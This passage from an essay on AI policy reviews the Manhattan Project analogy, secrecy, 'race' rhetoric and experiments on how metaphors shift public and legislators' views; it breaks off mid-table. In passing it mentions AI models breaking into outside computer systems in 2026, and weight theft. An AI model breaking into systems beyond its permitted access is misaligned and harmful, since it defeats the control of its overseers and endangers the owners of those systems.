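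A state project would also alarm other states. Fortune (2025) quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who object that such a plan assumes rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" rather than act to prevent it. Their theory of deterrence by sabotage rests on this reasoning. Private data centres could provoke the same fear, but rivals would find it harder to believe they are only for business if the government had announced a race for AGI.

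### Whether secrecy would buy time for safety

Some people hope that a secret project could get ahead, then use its lead to make the system safe before others catch up. Ord tested this idea against the history of the atomic bomb. British scientists finished a report on the feasibility of a bomb in July 1941, and by September a spy, John Cairncross, had sent Moscow a summary. Later spies sent about 10,000 typed pages, by one Soviet estimate. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas in AI would leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Ord therefore advises against leaving safety work until the end.

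Efforts to keep the project secret also revealed information about it. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of leading physicists disappeared from the journals. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an account of the project. In the second release, it removed a sentence about a fault that can shut down reactors. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned that the fault mattered.

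Secrecy may have worked in one important case. Szilárd persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his results on graphite, and the Germans never corrected their own measurement. But secrecy may not have been the reason, because Soviet physicists published the correct result in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

Ord's dates also allow a more hopeful reading than his. The Soviet Union had detailed bomb designs by October 1945 but did not test a bomb until 1949, because it still needed uranium, reactors and factories. Historians often estimate that spying saved it one or two years. Without the spies, the American lead might have been five or six years, so spying removed between a fifth and a third of it, and the physical bottleneck protected the rest. A shortage of advanced chips could similarly slow an AI rival that had stolen only ideas, though it would do much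 less to slow one that had stolen the weights.

Even a long lead is useful only if the leader uses it to work on safety. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years. In that time the Baruch Plan for international control failed, and the Americans built more bombs. An AI project would need a binding commitment to slow down once it was ahead, and anyone who suspected that the rival was catching up would press its managers not to slow down.

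Secrecy also harms safety. Outsiders learned about the AI incidents of 2026 because companies published accounts of them, which let other developers check their own tests for the same faults. A classified project might keep such incidents secret. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's deliberation and undermine the trust that co-operation needs. An adviser can reasonably recommend guarding the weights closely while sharing safety findings, although some findings, such as a method for removing a model's protections, would be dangerous to publish.

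### "Race" as a metaphor of its own

Politicians can call AI a race without mentioning the bomb. In July 2025 President Trump declared that America had started the AI race and "is going to win it", as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reports. Supporters of this view believe a direct contest with China over breakthroughs and technical standards will decide whether the world uses AI with democratic values or AI under the Communist Party's control. In an ordinary race, one runner wins, the others lose, and slowing down to check the track is a mistake.

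Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that merely talking about a race can encourage developers and governments to cut corners on safety and regulation, and can make conflict more likely. If one of two fairly cautious governments announces that it intends to win, the other may conclude that its rival will take risks, and each may then treat its own caution as a handicap. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that encourage collaboration instead. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) similarly complains that the usual metaphors stress competition over co-operation, and asks whether new ones could suggest other measures of success.

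American history offers some support. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but the United States was ahead, as it had been in the race with Germany for the atomic bomb. But both cases are better evidence about the effects of bad intelligence than about the effects of the word "race", since a false report of Soviet missiles would have frightened voters whatever metaphor came with it.

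Opponents of regulation have also used the word "race". When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, the head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", according to the Lawfare article, and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Others reply that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. The historian Niall Ferguson, in a working paper for the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers (Ferguson, 2026). He finds that money and physical limits are the only real constraints on either, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Even if a government stopped using the word "race", it would still face Chinese laboratories a few months behind American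 ones. Research that Hatz reviews suggests that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, so the small gap is a reason both to take the competition seriously and to doubt that anyone can win it.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not deny that competition exists, and their 2018 paper also considers the dangers of an actual race. The two positions are compatible, because the rivalry can be real and the way leaders talk about it can still make it worse. The positions differ on how much a change of language could achieve. It would probably achieve less now than in 2018, because several large companies and two governments are already committed.

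Ferguson's two races need different policies. A government can set safety rules for all the companies on its territory, so that none of them falls behind by complying, but it needs a foreign power's agreement to bind that power to the same rules. The lobbyists who opposed state laws used the race between countries as a reason not to regulate the race between companies. Some rules would help with both. A law that made developers isolate their test systems and protect their weights would slow them somewhat, and it would also make American models harder for a rival to steal.

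## Do metaphors change which policies the public supports?

People who object to calling AI a race assume that the word changes what voters and governments want. Psychologists can test claims like this with a survey experiment, in which they randomly give people texts that differ only in the metaphor and compare their answers. A difference too large to be chance is a framing effect, a change in opinion caused by how an issue is presented. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime, and other researchers have struggled to replicate their results.

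### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half of them read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two people who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and social reform (better schools, jobs, a search for causes). The categories came from an earlier survey of 28 people, who wanted to capture a real beast and cage or kill it, and to trace a real virus to its source and stop it spreading.

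Four online experiments followed. In the last two, before giving advice, people chose to investigate schools, the economy, the police or the prisons.

| Experiment | People recruited | What they read | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 485 | Several beast or virus phrases | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | 347 | One word, in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | 312 | No metaphor, but they first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | 64% | 65% |
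| 4 | 185 | One word, in the first sentence | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | 190 | One word, in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

In the first two experiments, the virus metaphor made readers less likely to favor enforcement, but a majority of them still did. That majority depended partly on how the researchers sorted the answers. Nearly a third of participants in the second experiment wrote only that Addison needed more police, which could mean arrests or prevention. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified these answers using a follow-up question about the role of the police, the share favoring enforcement fell to 59% among beast readers and 37% among virus readers.

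The third experiment suggests that the word has to describe crime to have an effect, and the fifth suggests that it has to come early enough to affect how people read what follows. Both conclusions rest on small samples that could easily miss a modest effect.

In the first experiment, only 3% of participants identified the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most pointed to the crime statistics. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found similar results when people chose from a list of solutions instead of writing their own. The 2011 online experiments took five or six minutes each and measured opinions only once, so they can't show whether the effect outlasted the session.

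### The failed replications and the reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers objected in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) that the original experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell which of the two metaphors had influenced people. They added a version that called crime a "problem". They also wrote versions without other phrases that might support either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". In two of their four experiments, they asked people for their views both before and after reading.

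The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four studies. In the largest, with 1,026 Americans, 53% of those who read "beast" put an enforcement measure first, compared with 55% of those who read "virus" and 56% of those who read "problem".

Reading about crime shifted opinions toward enforcement, whichever version people read. On a scale from 0 (only reform) to 2 (only enforcement), the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among Americans. Some of this may have been a sensible response to new facts, because the first question was about large cities in general and the second was about a city where crime was rising fast. Still, when opinions change after people read a metaphor, the subject may be the cause rather than the metaphor.

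Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). Both teams had counted one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, as enforcement. People asked to rate it in 2011 had placed it slightly on the enforcement side, at 59 out of 100, but a new group in 2014 placed it on the reform side, at 37. Ratings of the other four measures barely changed. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted it as reform. They combined answers from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with answers from a new experiment of their own, and found that 34% of beast readers and 30% of virus readers chose enforcement. Under the old classification, virus readers in the same data had chosen enforcement more often than beast readers.

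The new ratings give a real reason for the change, but reclassifying answers after a disappointing result also gives researchers another chance to find an effect. A second new experiment is more convincing because it left out the disputed measure and offered only police patrols or school reform. Among its 521 participants, 61% of those who read "beast" chose patrols, compared with 53% of those who read "virus". This gap of about 8 percentage points is less than half the 18-point gap in the first experiment in 2011.

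Thibodeau and Boroditsky originally described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. But in the two-option experiment, the gap between the parties was 22 points, nearly three times the gap between readers of the two metaphors.

A German replication gave weak support for an effect of metaphor. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 students and graduates and reported a successful replication. But the effect was statistically significant only when they tested for a difference in the predicted direction and left out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. It was not significant when they counted the mixed answers as the original study had.

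A small real effect would explain most of these results. Steen and colleagues calculated that an experiment like theirs needed at least 967 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, and nearly all the experiments on both sides had far fewer. On this evidence, one well-placed word might change the answers of a few people in a hundred. That could matter in a close referendum, but an adviser has little reason to expect a metaphor to win over a hostile public.

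### Metaphors compared with plain wording

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can give a steadier estimate than a single experiment. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) cites three that find metaphors more persuasive than literal wording on average, though the effects are small and vary widely. On Cohen's w, a measure of effect size often used in psychology, 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. The 8-point gap in the two-option crime experiment corresponds to 0.09, a small effect.

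An adviser usually has to choose between metaphors, such as calling a model an alien mind or autocomplete. The average effect of metaphors compared with plain wording doesn't help much with that choice. The adviser needs to know how the effects of the two metaphors differ, which requires comparing them directly, as in the crime experiments.

Ahrens and colleagues also ran three experiments that changed some of an argument's wording but kept the argument the same. Americans read an invented newspaper article in favour of sending UN troops to stop a conflict. Depending on the version, the whole region would be "trapped" in war (a familiar metaphor), "entangled" in it (a fresher one) or "involved" in it (literal wording). In the first experiment, with 331 people, the fresh metaphors raised ratings of the article's quality from 5.28 to 5.63 out of 7 compared with the literal version, and this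 was associated with a more favourable view of the policy.

With a shorter article, that route to support disappeared. Instead, readers who noticed that the metaphors were novel enjoyed the text more and then viewed the policy more favorably. Because the same people gave all these ratings in one sitting, it is hard to be sure that enjoying the article caused their support.

This would also be a different process from the one the beast and virus metaphors were meant to show, in which readers take a solution from the metaphor, such as hunting a beast, and apply it to crime. A metaphor may instead help by making an article more pleasant to read, which could work for almost any policy.

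### Hopeful and gloomy accounts of AI

Experiments on AI have mostly varied much more than a metaphor. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* compares a "social progress" frame with a "Pandora's box" frame in an online survey of Americans. The "Pandora's box" metaphor was the researchers' label, and respondents did not see it. Respondents in that group read one sentence saying that some people think AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could end humanity. The other group read that AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems.

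Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read the gloomy one and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film robots had no effect on their own, but they did affect opinion in combination with the sentences. Because the experiment was part of a single survey, the 4-point difference reflects an immediate reaction. A passing comparison with a parrot or a weapon may well change fewer people's opinions than the sentence about the end of humanity did.

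Longer texts have had clearer effects. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans, some read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Others read a matching article on the harm it would do, and a control group read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the hopeful article raised expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 and the gloomy one lowered them by 0.80. The gloomy article raised support for federal regulation by 0.21, while the hopeful one did not reduce it.

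These articles differed in topic as well as tone, since each combined several claims about AI. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a requirement that didn't apply to the control group, so the groups may have differed slightly in how carefully they read. Participants answered the questions straight after reading, and even then a page of one-sided argument changed support for regulation by only a fifth of a point.

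*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, which also offered people a real petition. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, and the rest read none. Among those who read none, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

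All three statements slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education policies. As with the reports on crime, simply raising the subject seems to have had some effect, whatever the speaker's slant. But the statements also promised particular policies, so respondents may have been reacting to those promises as well as to the tone.

Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the petition website. The optimistic and balanced statements made people roughly 3 points less willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues suggest that few parties campaign on AI partly because a politician who raises the subject may change what voters want without getting them to act.

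### Changing the topic or the definition

Some campaigners have asked which risks to talk about, rather than how to describe them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six topics: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe). Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

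Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk does not work as a theme for engaging the public. Their method supports a weaker claim, because it only ranks messages against each other. All the messages, including the lowest-ranked, might persuade many people who would otherwise have heard nothing, or all might persuade very few. The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they did not observe anyone doing either, and Battiston and colleagues' results show how much measuring behavior matters. The survey also took place before AI models broke into outside computer systems in 2026, and those break-ins may have made the more extreme risks easier to imagine.

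Wording did make some difference within a topic. One mental health message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the average for the whole topic. "Therapist" is close to a metaphor here, but the message was also a short story told in a strange voice, and any of these features might have put people off.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a larger programme that included real metaphors. The institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, wanted people to understand that AI can repeat society's prejudices. In 50 short interviews in December 2022, its researchers tested comparisons of AI to an amplifier that distorts sound, steroids, a telescope, a credit score and a rigged game, among other things.

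In a survey of 1,557 Americans, some respondents read only a definition of AI as a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data. Others also read that AI can "amplify" bias, with an explanation of how biased data lead to biased results and cause harm. A difference between these groups could come from the amplifier metaphor or from the explanation. To separate the two, researchers would need a third text that gives the same explanation but uses a plain verb such as "increase".

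The institute's pilot study tested definitions alone. In it, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions based on finding patterns in data, and answered the questions again. Their answers improved by the institute's standard whichever definition they read, and 21% said their understanding had changed. But everyone read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

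The institute's standard is now dated. It treated the belief that AI can think and reason just as humans can as a misconception. That belief is still doubtful if "just as" means "in the same way". But a definition that mentions only patterns in data can lead listeners to underestimate AI, as "stochastic parrot" can, so an adviser who borrows such a definition should probably also explain what current models can do.

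### The metaphors people already have

Listeners also bring their own comparisons to a briefing. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason, in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept 11,790 metaphors after removing answers that seemed to be written by a chatbot. They sorted most of these into 20 common types, such as tool, brain, god and thief, using software that groups similar texts and then reading the answers themselves.

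Over the period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer, according to automatic scores of the language. Cheng and colleagues recruited new people each month, so they measured change in the public as a whole and could not track how any one person's view developed.

The metaphors and their scores together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI, and slightly less of the variation in their willingness to use it. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who called it a thief trusted it less. This was not an experiment, so people's trust in AI could easily have shaped their choice of metaphor, rather than the other way around. An illustrator who thinks AI companies have taken her work will distrust them first and call AI a thief as a result. If so, persuading her to call it a tool would do little to change her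 views.

Trust and use are also different from support for a policy. Someone who trusts a chatbot with a tax question may still want the government to inspect the company behind it, and someone who calls AI a god may want strict controls for that reason. Cheng and colleagues' results are more useful to an adviser for learning what an audience may already believe. For instance, a speaker who calls AI a "country of geniuses" will find some listeners who already think of it as a brain and others who think of it as a thief.

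Cheng and colleagues cite the crime experiments as showing that the virus metaphor led people to endorse rehabilitation over punishment. This overstates the result of the first experiment, in which most people who read the virus metaphor still wanted enforcement, and it omits the later dispute over the experiments. Policy advisers are likely to encounter the finding in this simplified form.

### Reminding people of nuclear accidents

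Historical analogies could work differently from a single word because they give the listener a whole case to reason from. *Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?* (Boscarino, 2016) describes an older experiment by Thomas Gilovich in which students advised on how to respond to a dictatorship threatening a small democracy. Those whose text alluded to the Second World War favoured intervention more often than those whose text alluded to Vietnam. In another study Boscarino cites, people were more willing to act on climate change after researchers compared carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere to water filling a bath.

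Boscarino's own experiment tested analogies on a subject people already had strong opinions about. In August and December 2015, pollsters asked 2,544 American adults about nuclear power. One group heard no introduction. The other three heard about the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, either alone or with a comparison to the accident at Chernobyl or the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Boscarino expected the comparisons to reduce support for nuclear power, as anti-nuclear campaigners had hoped when they used them.

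Overall, the reminders made no significant difference to how safe people thought nuclear power was or whether they supported it, but among Republicans they backfired. Of the Republicans who heard about an accident, 75% called nuclear power safe and 49% strongly supported it, compared with 65% and 35% of those who heard nothing. The reminders had no significant effect on Democrats or independents. Boscarino suggests that Republicans, who were already more favourable to nuclear power, were defending their side's position against an attack.

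Everyone who heard about an accident also heard that some people consider nuclear power a reliable domestic source of energy. The control group did not hear this, so Republicans may have been responding to that argument rather than to the accident. The main comparison also counts people who heard only about Fukushima as having heard an analogy, although for them it was just an example of a nuclear accident. The pollsters asked for opinions immediately, so the results don't show whether the Republicans felt the same a month later.

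Even with these faults, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a frightening precedent will frighten everyone. Nuclear power had divided the American parties for decades, but in late 2024 AI did not yet divide them in the same way. Battiston and colleagues found that people who were hopeful about AI were moved more by the pessimistic statement, and worried people more by the optimistic one, rather than becoming more entrenched in their views. A comparison between AI and Chernobyl might therefore still persuade people across party lines. It would probably become less persuasive if one party adopted it as a slogan, and legislators may react differently because they depend on their party more than most voters do.

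## Do metaphors and stories about AI move policymakers?

Legislators, officials and their staff may react to a comparison differently from survey respondents. They have aides who can check a lobbyist's story, and many have already taken public positions. But they also have to decide on dozens of subjects they have no time to study, and a vivid case may be all they remember of a briefing. Political scientists have run several experiments on working politicians, one of which used messages about AI.

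### Six emails about AI

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment, which randomly varies a treatment in a real setting and measures real behaviour. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank, which emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random.

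| Content | Competition frame | Ethics frame |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | The growing rivalry between the United States and China | The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error |
| Expert information | Facts and a fact sheet on economic and geopolitical effects | Facts and a fact sheet on social and ethical effects |
| Control | Background on the think tank | Background on the think tank |

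The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if anyone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

Engagement was 28% higher among offices that received expert information than in the control group, and 34% higher among those that received a narrative. Schiff and Schiff round the second figure to 30% in an article for a general audience. Both figures are relative, and neither the paper's abstract nor the article gives the rates behind them. Anyone planning a campaign would need the control group's rate to estimate how many more offices would engage. If 5 in 100 control offices engaged, a 34% rise means 6.7 in 100, or one extra office for every 59 emails. If 20 in 100 engaged, the same rise means 26.8 in 100, or one extra office for every 15 emails.

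Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories were as effective as facts, and the small gap between 28% and 34% doesn't show that stories work better. Legislators of both parties engaged as much with the ethics emails as with the competition emails. Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had done little on AI.

A click shows that someone in the office was curious, but that person may have been an aide, and may have wanted material to argue against the think tank. Nobody measured whether the emails changed an opinion or a vote. The control email linked only to the think tank's website, so part of the increase in clicks may have come from offering something more interesting to read. This doesn't affect the comparison between stories and facts, since both groups were offered something to read.

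The competition emails came closest to testing a metaphor, because politicians who talk about an AI race usually mean rivalry with China. But the two frames covered different subjects, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a word like "race". It also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when emails about AI were still unusual in state capitols.

Other email experiments give mixed evidence on what gets politicians' attention. Senninger and Seeberg (2024), in *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, offered Danish political candidates reports on public concern about a problem, rival parties' attention to it, news stories or statistics. According to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*, more than 6,000 candidates took part, and statistics and public opinion drew the most clicks. Penn State researchers who work on subjects such as substance use found that personal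 stories may help, as Brennen (2025) reports in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*. Once read, however, stories can also reduce support for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) warn that policy stories can have this effect on state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

### From attention to support

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports the first of Adam Zelizer's experiments on whether information changes what legislators do. To run it, he worked as an unpaid intern for a veterans' caucus in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and met with about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills he had picked at random. Each meeting took about 15 minutes and came with a page of research. He then checked which bills the legislators publicly sponsored.

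The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) reports that about one briefing in 20 produced a new sponsor. Because few legislators sponsored any given bill to begin with, this was a relative increase of about 60%, which sounds much more impressive.

The briefings also influenced legislators who had not attended them. Legislators in that state shared offices, and for every five whom a briefing persuaded directly, about three more signed on because an office mate had heard it. Christian Fong found something similar in the US Congress. When a member joined a committee in mid-session, colleagues who usually sponsored that member's bills began voting with the member about four more times a session. An adviser who convinces a legislator whom others trust on technology may therefore influence several votes, though Zelizer expects weaker effects on controversial subjects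 than on veterans' bills.

Who gives the briefing also matters. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) had a legislative staffer and an outside advocate present the same research on veterans' bills to different legislators. Legislators on the staffer's list became about 4 percentage points more likely to sponsor the bills, after the researchers adjusted for chance differences in the bills the two presenters covered. Legislators on the advocate's list became no more likely to sponsor them, even though he was a disabled veteran with good contacts in the legislature and met 22 of the 24. The lists were small, with 29 legislators on the staffer's and 24 on the advocate's, so luck may explain some of the difference.

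In three further experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators at a time in a northern state and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. Adding a page of research made no detectable difference in two of the experiments. The third compared legislators who received an email with legislators who received nothing, and nobody in either group tweeted. Some offices replied with thanks and brief praise for education. An email can evidently get a legislator's attention without changing their position, so the clicks Schiff and Schiff measured are weak evidence of influence.

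Most people who brief legislators on frontier AI work for companies or campaign groups, so they are more like advocates than staffers. Their choice of metaphor may matter less than whether a trusted staffer repeats it.

### Whether officials are harder to sway

Political experience does not seem to protect people from the best-known framing effect. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel a classic problem. In its usual form, a disease threatens 600 people and participants choose between two programmes. Some read that the first will certainly save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and a one-third chance that nobody dies and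 a two-thirds chance that all 600 die under the second.

Both versions give the same numbers, so a consistent person would answer them the same way. The *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* show that 41% of politicians chose the gamble when they read about lives saved, and 80% did when they read about deaths. For citizens, the figures were 36% and 71%. The politicians' shift was slightly larger, but there were only 154 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

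This is good evidence that politicians respond to wording, but weaker evidence of how they respond to metaphors. "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome, whereas calling AI a weapon instead of an autocomplete adds a claim about what AI can do. A legislator who changes position after hearing "weapon" may have been careless or may have learned something.

In the same project, researchers asked 382 politicians about a government loan programme that had fallen short of its target by either $50 million or $200 million. When asked whether the government should put in another $100 million to recover the shortfall, 84% of politicians said yes, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues see this as a stronger tendency to keep spending because of past losses. Yet the politicians were, if anything, slightly less willing to continue after the larger loss, so they may simply have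 liked the programme more than citizens did. Under either explanation, a large state AI project would be hard to cancel.

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, collected 26 studies that had run the same experiment on elites and the public. The two groups responded by significantly different amounts in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Kertzer attributes many of the gaps in attitudes between the two groups to "basic compositional differences", such as age and education, rather than expertise, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020).

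Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed Kertzer's calculation but found a problem with his conclusion. Of the 139 treatments left after they removed placebos and other unsuitable cases, only 30 had a significant effect on elites and only 28 on the public. Two groups that both ignore a message will look alike, but this doesn't show that they would respond alike to a message that worked.

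Among the 30 treatments that affected elites, 19 affected the public by a significantly different amount. That probably exaggerates the gap between the two groups, because selecting treatments with large effects on elites also selects some whose effects looked large by chance. The results suggest that framing can affect officials, but it is unclear how closely their reactions match the public's. The small effects of metaphors in experiments on the public are therefore a reasonable first guess at their effects on officials.

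### Whether Congress follows the public's frames

Campaigners who can't get a meeting often hope that politicians will pick up a description of AI from the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs of this in Twitter messages from 2017 to 2019 and, for comparison, in New York Times articles. Software sorted both by three frames: ethics (such as bias and privacy), innovation (growth and productivity) and competition (mainly with China).

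| Source | All AI items | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 242,804 (5%) | 925,642 (19%) | 189,640 (4%) |
| Congress tweets | 1,477 | 413 (28%) | 417 (28%) | 187 (13%) |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 3,921 (68%) | 5,170 (90%) | 3,957 (69%) |

The newspaper's percentages are not comparable with the others because an article could contain all three frames and had much more room for them than a tweet. Members of Congress used the ethics and innovation frames about equally often, while the public used the innovation frame nearly four times as often as the ethics frame.

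Schiff then tested whether one group's messages predicted another's. In its simplest form, the method fits an equation such as:

Congress now = a + b × Congress before + c × public before + error

The b term accounts for Congress's tendency to keep discussing the same subjects. If c is reliably above zero, public messages help predict what Congress will discuss next.

The public led members of Congress in discussing AI in general and in using the innovation frame, but not in discussing ethics. Schiff had thought the public might have special influence on ethics, because ordinary people bear the harm when a system makes a mistake about them. Members of Congress who talked about ethics seem to have taken their lead from others.

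Prediction is weak evidence of influence, though, as Schiff acknowledges. If a company announces an impressive product on Monday, the public may tweet about it that evening and a senator on Wednesday. The public's tweets would then predict the senator's, even if the announcement prompted both. Tweets also commit a politician to very little, and the congressional data are thin. All the members together sent fewer than ten messages about AI a week, of which only about one mentioned competition.

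A separate study suggests that adopting a frame may commit a government to little. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. Ethics received perhaps more attention in them than in any earlier technology policy, but broad statements about it often led to no specific measures. Where measures did follow, officials sometimes justified them on economic grounds, for example by arguing that consumers would be more willing to adopt trustworthy AI.

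### Did the analogy cause the decision?

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers argued about Vietnam by comparing it with Korea, Munich, and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954. Sceptics suspect that leaders make such decisions on other grounds and then look for a precedent. Yuen Foong Khong, a scholar of international relations, examined that suspicion in *Analogies at War* (1992).

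In Khong's account, decision-makers can use an analogy to work out what kind of situation they face, how much is at stake and what response might work. They can also use it to judge how likely each option is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what could go wrong.

Khong looked for evidence in declassified records and interviews. If officials used analogies only to sell a decision, they should appear mainly in speeches, but Khong also found them in closed meetings and internal memos. Khong also asked whether an analogy could explain why Johnson chose one option over others that would have served the same interests. By July 1965 the options ranged from withdrawal to all-out bombing, and Johnson chose to send large numbers of ground troops without invading North Vietnam.

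The Munich agreement of 1938, which let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, could explain why withdrawal from Vietnam seemed unacceptable. But it fitted the harsher options at least as well as the one Johnson chose. Korea fitted his choice more closely. American troops had driven back an invasion from the north in 1950, and China had entered the war when they advanced too far. That experience gave reasons both to send troops and to show restraint.

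George Ball, a senior State Department official, told his colleagues that South Vietnam was not like South Korea, partly because it lacked a stable government. He thought the French defeat was the better guide, but he lost the argument. Khong argues that this happened because officials tend to choose a precedent that looks similar on the surface and keep using it even when someone points out the differences.

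Officials also try to persuade each other in private, so a memo may be meant to persuade as much as a speech is. Johnson had other reasons to be careful about China, which bordered North Vietnam and had tested an atomic bomb in 1964. Khong's method makes it likely that the Korean analogy influenced the decision, but it can't show what Johnson would have done without it.

For AI, Khong's approach suggests asking whether officials used a comparison in private, whether they used it before settling on a policy, and whether it explains the details of the policy they chose. The president's order compares the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the comparison poorly explains the mission's details. A planner who had reasoned from the Manhattan Project would have been more likely to propose a secret programme with one goal than research grants and a computing platform for scientists. The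 Energy Department also runs laboratories that the Manhattan Project founded, which would be enough to make the comparison appealing.

The congressional commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" offers stronger evidence that an analogy can shape policy. It asked for a top priority rating for AI suppliers, a detail that a general wish to beat China would not have produced by itself. But the Pentagon already used such ratings for weapons programmes, so the commissioners could have got the idea there rather than from the Manhattan Project. Early drafts might show whether they started from the analogy or added it to a plan they already had.

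Records of that kind are scarce for AI because the decisions are so recent. Some of the best evidence may be in legislators' private messages. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private Signal chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", where Democratic state lawmakers share bill language and compare notes on industry lobbying. If those messages survive, researchers could see which comparisons the lawmakers use with each other and whether any comparison appeared before the bill it supposedly inspired.

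### What officials know, and how partisan AI has become

An official who knows little about AI is less able to judge whether a metaphor fits. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials in American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. It found that 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Roughly a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflicts or the chance of a war between great powers. Comparisons with nuclear weapons are most relevant to these subjects, where local officials have the least experience to test them against.

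ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and opinions changed a great deal.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
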